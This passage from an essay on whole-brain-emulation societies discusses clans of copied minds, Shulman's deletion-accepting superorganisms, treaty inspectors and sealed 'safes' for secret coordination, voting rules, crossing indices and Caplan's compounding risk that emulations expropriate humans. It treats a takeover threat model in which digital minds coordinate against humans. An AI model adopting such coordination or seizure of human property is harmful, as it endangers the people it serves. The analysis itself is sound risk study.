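A clan, made up of copies of the same person, would start with more human connections than any of the other divisions. Every copy would remember the original's parents, children and friends, and if two clans quarreled, each original's family could side with its own clan. A living original would be a particularly strong link, since no other human would understand the copies so well.

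The earliest clans might not have a living original. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and to be of people at the peak of their careers, who might leave behind spouses and children. He expects later scans to be of young people, who are better able to learn. If those scans left the originals alive, the copies might have a human counterpart for decades of calendar time.

Very few humans would have any such tie. If a thousand originals each had a hundred close friends and relatives, with no overlap, 100,000 humans would be connected to a clan, or about one person in 80,000. The few hundred originals that Hanson mentioned to MIT IDE would connect even fewer. Nearly everyone else would see clans as a nested division, knowing no members and having no reason to prefer one clan to another.

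Even a devoted relative could not keep in touch with every member of a large clan. A mother whose daughter had a million copies could give each of them only about half a minute a year, even if she never slept. The copies might still love her and want to protect her, but they could do that by exempting her from whatever they did to other humans, as Ines might have exempted Paul.

These ties would also weaken with time. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation lives through about 83 years in a calendar month. While the mother aged a month, each of her daughter's copies could have a long career, a marriage and another set of friends. Employers could slow this by going back to early scans, but Hanson expects most working emulations to have at least 50 years of experience, and some several centuries.

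Contracts might keep a clan connected to its original after affection had faded. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent. If the law required consent, an original could demand a share of the clan's income before agreeing to a scan, perhaps with part reserved for her family or town. More humans would then have a stake in that clan's success. But the clan might resent the payments, especially if no living member remembered agreeing to them.

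Scanning many more people would probably help more. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. They call this prediction "weaker and more scenario-dependent" than their main ones. Laboratories might, for example, already have many scans by the time anyone learned to run them, so many different people could become emulations at once.

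If a million people started clans, and each had a hundred close friends and relatives, as many as one human in eighty could have a tie to an emulation. Power would also be less concentrated, because no handful of clans would start out controlling every important job. Both benefits come from having more originals, since a million extra copies of one person would bring no new relatives and might make that person's clan dominant.

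In 1994, Hanson thought that if scanning was expensive but copying was cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Delaying uploads would make this worse, because cheaper hardware would let the earliest ones multiply and gain experience faster. Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

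Even if many different people were emulated at first, most emulations might soon be copies of a few originals if employers kept copying only the most productive workers. Governments could limit the number of copies per person, but this would be hard to enforce for much the same reason as a minimum wage. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who wants 10,000 workers. Running each one costs $1 a year, and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John can pay $1,000,000 a year in wages, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them. The copies would not complain, so a government might have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload.

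### Could rival clans act as one?

If only a few humans had ties to any clan, rivalry between clans would divide emulations but do little to connect them with humans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives reasons to doubt that even these divisions would last. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. A clan of ordinary copies need not be a superorganism, but he thinks competition would tend to produce superorganisms.

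His argument starts with the productivity lost when human workers get tired, bored and distracted. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, run a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this could multiply output several times on tasks shorter than about an hour. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations who feared deletion would try to escape this treatment, while members of a superorganism would accept it.

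With wages near the cost of hardware, a clan that worked even slightly more cheaply than its rivals could bid up the price of computing until they could no longer afford to run. Clans that accepted deletion could therefore become most of the population, even if most people scanned would have refused it.

Such a clan could also keep its members loyal. It could test a saved copy exhaustively, then make as many copies as it needed and delete each one before experience changed its values. Shulman imagines a whole army or police force with identical motives. He also describes two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-interested people would refuse to attack. The clan could replace its losses, so it might see them as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. Humans facing such a clan could not rely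 on its members' fear of death to deter it.

Shulman's proposal for cooperation between clans matters even more to whether emulations would form a bloc. Two clans that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, each including copies from both clans. The inspectors would run inside a program that all sides could examine and would see the same evidence. Each could raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. Regularly returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Shulman thinks that with enough members, this system could grow into a single world authority.

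Hanson describes a smaller device of the same kind, in which two emulations each put a short-lived copy into a sealed "safe". The copies can share secrets, but only a one-word answer, such as yes or no, leaves the safe. One emulation could thus prove to another that she would agree with a plan if she knew its details. With safes and joint inspectors, a few hundred clans might overcome the distrust that Madison expected among conspirators. However, neither Hanson nor Shulman applies these tools to a plot against humans.

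Sotala (2009) goes further than Shulman in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*. He expects copies of one person to trust each other as they trust themselves and to connect their minds directly, because sharing knowledge would make them more productive. These clans might gradually merge into group minds and outcompete emulations who remained individuals. If so, clans would be much more united than human families, but copies of the same person would connect with each other before different clans did.

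Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that loyalty and shared values have always been strongest in small units. The cells of one brain share more than the members of a species, and a team shares more than a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and checking that their values still match takes a lot of effort. Hanson thought emulations might make somewhat larger units possible, but he saw no reason to expect one the size of a civilisation.

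He also thought that a clan would lose knowledge by constantly deleting its members, because copies in different jobs would learn different things and there might be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. A clan that kept returning to a single saved version would innovate less, and that version might be worse at each task than a specialist. In his 1994 essay, he added that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, so a member of a million-copy family might try especially hard to be different.

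Contracts could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. Clans would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving their members, and Hanson thinks applying the same rights within each clan would cost little more.

Reason's reviewer doubts that copies would keep such agreements, because each would be fully aware and have its own identity. Shulman cites a survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. This supports his claim that some people would accept deletion, but answering a questionnaire is much easier than going through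 with deletion. If many copies resisted, the sharpest conflict might be within each clan, between copies due for deletion and the members who ordered it.

Hanson's objections are strong against a single superorganism with shared values, but much weaker against Shulman's treaties, because the inspection teams are designed for clans that do not share values. Hanson says that people can coordinate without shared values, and his post does not discuss the teams. In his scenario, shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Some clans could then seek human support, but a coalition of all the clans against humans would need only a few hundred members.

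The treaties could also protect humans if the clans agreed not to seize property from one another or from humans. Inspectors could then check for violations faster than any human official could. Humans could not join the inspection teams, but they might insist on including copies of people they trusted. Similarly, Shulman thinks the best course may be to select, test and train the earliest emulations carefully, so that whatever they later build reflects human values.

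### Sharing one vote

A legislature gives humans and emulations a way to settle disputes over rent, work and speed, but which divisions mattered would depend on its voting rules. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, asked in *Ideas wanted* what should happen to "one person, one vote" when people can be copied repeatedly. If every copy had a vote, a clan could gain votes cheaply by making slow copies, because a thousand copies running at human speed cost about as much as one typical emulated worker.

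In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote, along with that person's other rights, so copying would bring no extra political power. The upload would inherit the vote if the scan destroys the original; otherwise the human and the copies would divide it. Hanson has suggested weighting votes by speed instead, which would remove the advantage of making many slow copies, though he says it would require intrusive monitoring.

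The results would differ enormously. Suppose a city has a million humans and a thousand clans, each with a million copies running at a thousand times human speed, and none of the originals is alive:

| Rule | Human votes | Emulation votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| One vote for each original person | 1 million | 1,000 |

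Weighting votes by speed would also remove most of the political value of an alliance between humans and slow emulations. Ten million retirees at human speed would have as many votes as 10,000 typical workers.

Dearnaley's rule would stop emulations from outvoting humans, but might give them a reason to unite. Each copy in this city would have a millionth of a human's vote. Fast and slow emulations, tenants of every landlord and members of every clan would share this complaint. Dearnaley warns that uploads would be upset if society treated them as second-class citizens. In a discussion below his essay, he adds that an advanced society cannot safely have even a small number of very dissatisfied people with the skills to sabotage it.

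The rule might work better where the original was still alive. A human and her copies would have to agree on how to cast their vote, which would give them a regular reason to negotiate. But a clan could debate the question for months of its own time during a single morning of hers, and few humans would be originals.

In his debate with Hanson, Hughes raised a possible compromise, a legislature with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. If the first gave each clan one vote and the second gave each copy one, humans would control the first chamber in this city and emulations the second. Neither group could pass a law alone, so a politician who wanted to pass one would need support from both and would have a reason to look for issues on which some humans and some emulations already agreed.

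## A numerical comparison of crossed, nested and aligned divisions

This comparison uses an invented population of 200 humans and 800 emulations, all with jobs. In the crossed arrangement, two firms each employ 100 humans and 400 emulations. In the nested arrangement, one firm employs all the humans, and two others employ 400 emulations each. In the aligned arrangement, one firm employs all the humans and another employs all the emulations.

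Fragmentation depends on how many pairs of emulations share an employer. The 800 emulations form 319,600 pairs. If two firms employ 400 each, 159,600 pairs, or about 50%, share an employer. If one firm employs all 800, every pair shares an employer.

The simplest measure of bridging is how many of an emulation's colleagues are human. In a crossed firm, 100 of her 499 colleagues are human, or about 20%. In the nested and aligned arrangements, none are. The nested arrangement therefore fragments emulations as much as the crossed one but bridges as little as the aligned one. Both counts measure opportunities to form loyalties rather than actual loyalties.

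### Two measures of crossing

Researchers who compare many countries usually want a single number for how much two divisions cross. One candidate is Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two divisions are associated. Here, V is 0 if knowing someone's employer doesn't help predict whether they are human, and 1 if it is enough to tell for certain. Selway's index of crossing is 1 minus V, so higher numbers mean more crossing.

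By the formula in MathWorld's *Cramér's V*,

V = √(χ² / (n × m)),

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever division has fewer. There are two kinds of mind, so m is 1. The remaining term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the actual numbers are from those expected if the divisions were unrelated.

In the nested arrangement, humans are 20% of the population, so the firm of 200 would be expected to have 40 humans and 160 emulations, but it has 200 humans and no emulations. Calculating χ² involves squaring the gap between the actual and expected numbers for each group and dividing by the expected number. This gives 160²/40 = 640 for the humans and 160²/160 = 160 for the missing emulations. Each of the two emulation firms adds 100, which brings the total to 1,000. V is therefore √(1,000/1,000), or 1. The aligned arrangement also gives 1, and the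 crossed arrangement gives 0 because its actual and expected numbers match.

Rae and Taylor proposed another index in 1970, which Gordon and colleagues define as the proportion of all pairs of people who are in the same group on one division but in different groups on the other. The 1,000 workers form 499,500 pairs. In the crossed arrangement, 170,000 pairs are two workers of the same kind with different employers, and 80,000 are a human and an emulation with the same employer, so the index is about 0.50.

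The table adds a fourth arrangement, in which a single firm employs everybody:

| Arrangement | Emulation pairs with the same employer | Human share of an emulation's colleagues | Cramér's V | Rae and Taylor's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nested | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Aligned | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| One firm for everybody | 100% | 20% | Undefined | 0.32 |

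Cramér's V is the same for the nested and aligned arrangements, so it does not reflect the fragmentation in the nested one. Rae and Taylor's index differs between those two but is the same for the nested arrangement and the single firm. The score comes from 160,000 pairs in both cases, but these are pairs of emulations with different employers in the nested arrangement and pairs of a human and an emulation who work together in the single firm. Neither measure alone distinguishes fragmentation from bridging.

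Selway's wording of the definition would avoid this problem. He adds that when people share a group on one division but belong to different groups on the other, those different groups must also include people from outside the shared group. Emulations in the nested firms would not qualify, because their employers have no human workers. But his formula omits this condition and still gives 0.32.

Reporting the two parts of the index separately is better. The share of pairs who are the same kind of mind but have different employers is 0.34 in the crossed arrangement, 0.32 in the nested one, and 0 in the aligned one and the single firm. The share who are different kinds of mind but have the same employer is 0.16 in the crossed arrangement, 0.32 in the single firm, and 0 in the nested and aligned arrangements.

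Both measures can also stay the same when humans are very rare. If a large population had 999 emulations for every human, and two firms of equal size each had the same mix, V would still be 0 and Rae and Taylor's index about 0.50. But only about one in a thousand of an emulation's colleagues would be human.

On Selway's index, Latin America averages 0.99 for the crossing of ethnicity with religion, compared with a world average of 0.72, which he attributes to the strength of Catholicism across the region. Ethnic groups there share a religion, much as everyone shares an employer in the single firm, so a high score can reflect a lot of bridging and very little fragmentation. Switzerland scores 0.70 because its German and French speakers include many Protestants and many Catholics, while 185 of the 188 Italian speakers in the survey were Catholic.

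The choice of measure can therefore change which countries look most crossed. When Selway compared his index with Rae and Taylor's for language and religion, the correlation across countries was only 0.32.

Selway also acknowledges that his index covers only two divisions at a time and treats them as equally important. It assumes that nobody belongs to more than one group within the same division, so it would be hard to apply to a clan that made decisions as a unit but had members in both firms.

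### Caplan's 40% a year

These figures describe one moment, but Caplan was concerned with how risk builds up over time. In his June 2016 review at Econlib, he argued that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

He did not give the number of generations, but it follows from the other two figures. If the chance of expropriation is 0.5%, humans have a 99.5% chance of keeping their property through one generation. Their chance of keeping it through n generations is 0.995ⁿ. A 40% chance of losing it leaves a 60% chance of keeping it, so

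0.995ⁿ = 0.6, which gives n = ln 0.6 / ln 0.995 ≈ 102.

A round 100 generations gives 39.4%. Caplan said that emulations would experience "millennia" in a human year. At 2,500 times human speed, for example, a human year would contain 100 generations of 25 years each.

Hanson's own numbers suggest fewer generations a year. At his typical speed of a thousand times human, there are only 10 if each lasts a century, like the careers he described to MIT IDE, and the annual risk falls to about 5%. If each lasts 25 years, there are 40, and the risk is about 18%. *Variations* puts the typical speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human. Across that range, with generations of 25 to 100 years, Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation could mean an annual risk of anywhere from about 1% to 55%.

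It is also unclear why the risk should depend on generations. If the danger comes from young emulations who have never known a human, each new generation brings a new risk. If it comes from things humans do, such as passing a law that lets owners delete emulations, new dangers arise only as fast as humans act, however fast the emulations run. Faster emulations would have more subjective time to plan a response to each law.

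With 100 generations a year, even a large cut in the risk per generation can leave a high risk over a decade. A tenfold cut, from 0.5% to 0.05%, lowers the annual risk to 4.9%. But ten years contain 1,000 generations, so the risk over a decade is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, which is the risk humans faced in a single year before the cut. To keep the risk below 5% for a decade, the chance per generation would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.005%.

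### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. His book called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world, which he said was quite different from telling readers not to worry. He expected the era to last a year or two, and he could say little about what would happen afterwards, even if humans survived it.

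In his answer to Hanson, Caplan dismissed the point about guarantees. He said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the era, and asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?"

That overstates his own calculation, which concerned losing property, not being killed, and gave a chance of less than half in the first year. With 100 generations a year, the risk passes 50% after about seventeen months, still within the year or two that Hanson expected, and reaches 63% by the end of two years. Hanson's reply did not dispute the 0.5% or how Caplan multiplied it. Two of his later posts about their dispute, *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and *Caplan Debate Status*, discuss economic growth and whether emulations would be docile slaves, but not the calculation.

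### If the risk changes over time

Caplan's multiplication is correct if the risk is the same in every generation. The risk after a thousand generations of peace would then be just as high as in the first generation. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant risk has this property. But people usually expect relations between two groups to depend on their history.

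Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out how anything, from computer data to a civilisation, could survive indefinitely. If the yearly risk is constant, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. But if the risk falls quickly enough, the chance can remain well above zero. In one of his examples, the risk shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, and the total risk over an infinite future is no greater than that of a limited number of years at the original risk.

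For emulations, if the chance of expropriation started at 0.5% and each generation's chance was 1% lower than the last (0.5%, then 0.495%, and so on), the total risk over all future generations would equal that of about 100 generations at 0.5%. Humans would face a 39% chance of ever losing their property, instead of a 39% chance in the first year alone. The table compares this with other possibilities, again assuming 100 generations a year:

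| Chance of expropriation per generation | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| Constant at 0.05% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| Starts at 0.5%, falls by 1% each generation | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Starts at 0.5%, rises by 1% each generation | 58% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Starts at 0.05%, rises by 1% each generation | 8% | 27% | Nearly 100% |

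The risk of a split would fall over time if emulations became more integrated with humans, for example if each generation had more human colleagues or more savings in the same funds as humans. It would rise if mixed firms and parties gradually separated into human and emulation ones. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expected the risk to rise.

The direction of change can matter more than the starting point. After three years, a society that started at 0.05% but was sorting would have a cumulative risk of about 61%, compared with about 38% for one that started at 0.5% but was integrating.

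However, the falling risk in the table requires very fast integration. A 1% fall in each generation cuts the risk by almost two thirds in a calendar year. If the chance per generation halved only once a year, which would still be fast for courts and legislatures, humans would have a 63% chance of eventually losing their property. Most of that risk would come in the first year, before the first halving. This is a reason to integrate institutions before most emulations start running fast.

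### Whether each generation is a new gamble

Caplan's calculation also assumes that what happens in one generation does not affect the next. People make the same assumption when they argue that even a small yearly chance of nuclear war makes war inevitable. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that human interactions are more like "loaded dice" than coin flips. It says nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A failed attempt to seize human property might similarly frighten emulations and humans into building better safeguards. But it might also lead both sides to arm for the next attempt, which would raise the risk.

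Generations could also resemble each other too much for their risks to be independent. If most emulations in every generation were copies of the same thousand people, each generation might be about equally willing to rob humans. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these people would never expropriate humans, and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, in which case each generation has a 5% chance of doing so. The risk in the first generation is then 0.5%, as in Caplan's example. But the risk over the first year is about 10%, not 39%, and it never rises above 10% however many generations follow.

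In this example, a long peace is good evidence that the emulations were harmless all along. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses the same statistical problem in measurements of how long AI agents can work before failing. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, averaging over them makes the overall risk seem to fall with time. After a hundred peaceful generations, humans would have reason to feel safer, but they could not tell from the peace alone whether integration had worked.

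### Dividing the emulations

Independence also matters between groups living at the same time. In the aligned arrangement, all 800 emulations work for one firm, and suppose that this firm has a 0.5% chance per generation of trying to seize the humans' property and succeeding. The nested arrangement splits them into two firms of 400. If each firm has its own 0.5% chance of trying, and the two decide independently, the result depends on how strong they are:

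- If they can succeed only by acting together in the same generation, the chance is 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025% per generation. This comes to about 0.25% a year.
- If either can succeed alone, humans face two independent threats in each generation, and the chance rises to about 63% a year.

Compared with the aligned arrangement, fragmentation could therefore make humans much safer or put them in more danger. With 400 emulations against 200 humans, either firm might be strong enough to act alone. The other might defend the humans to stop its rival from growing stronger, but in the nested arrangement it would have no human colleagues to protect.

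Even if the firms had to act together, they might not decide independently. Eubanks finds that keeping many copies of something protects it only if the copies do not all fail for the same reason. In the nested arrangement, a law threatening all emulations could give both firms the same motive in the same generation. If they always wanted to attack at the same time, the risk would return to 39% a year.

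The crossed arrangement might reduce the chance that either firm would want to attack, because each would be robbing some of its own staff. Nobody has measured this effect in emulations. Gubler and Selway found that civil war was nearly twelve times less likely where divisions crossed, though this figure probably overstates the effect of crossing. If the chance of expropriation fell by the same factor, from 0.5% to about 0.04% per generation, the risk of expropriation would be about 4% in the first year and 34% over ten years.
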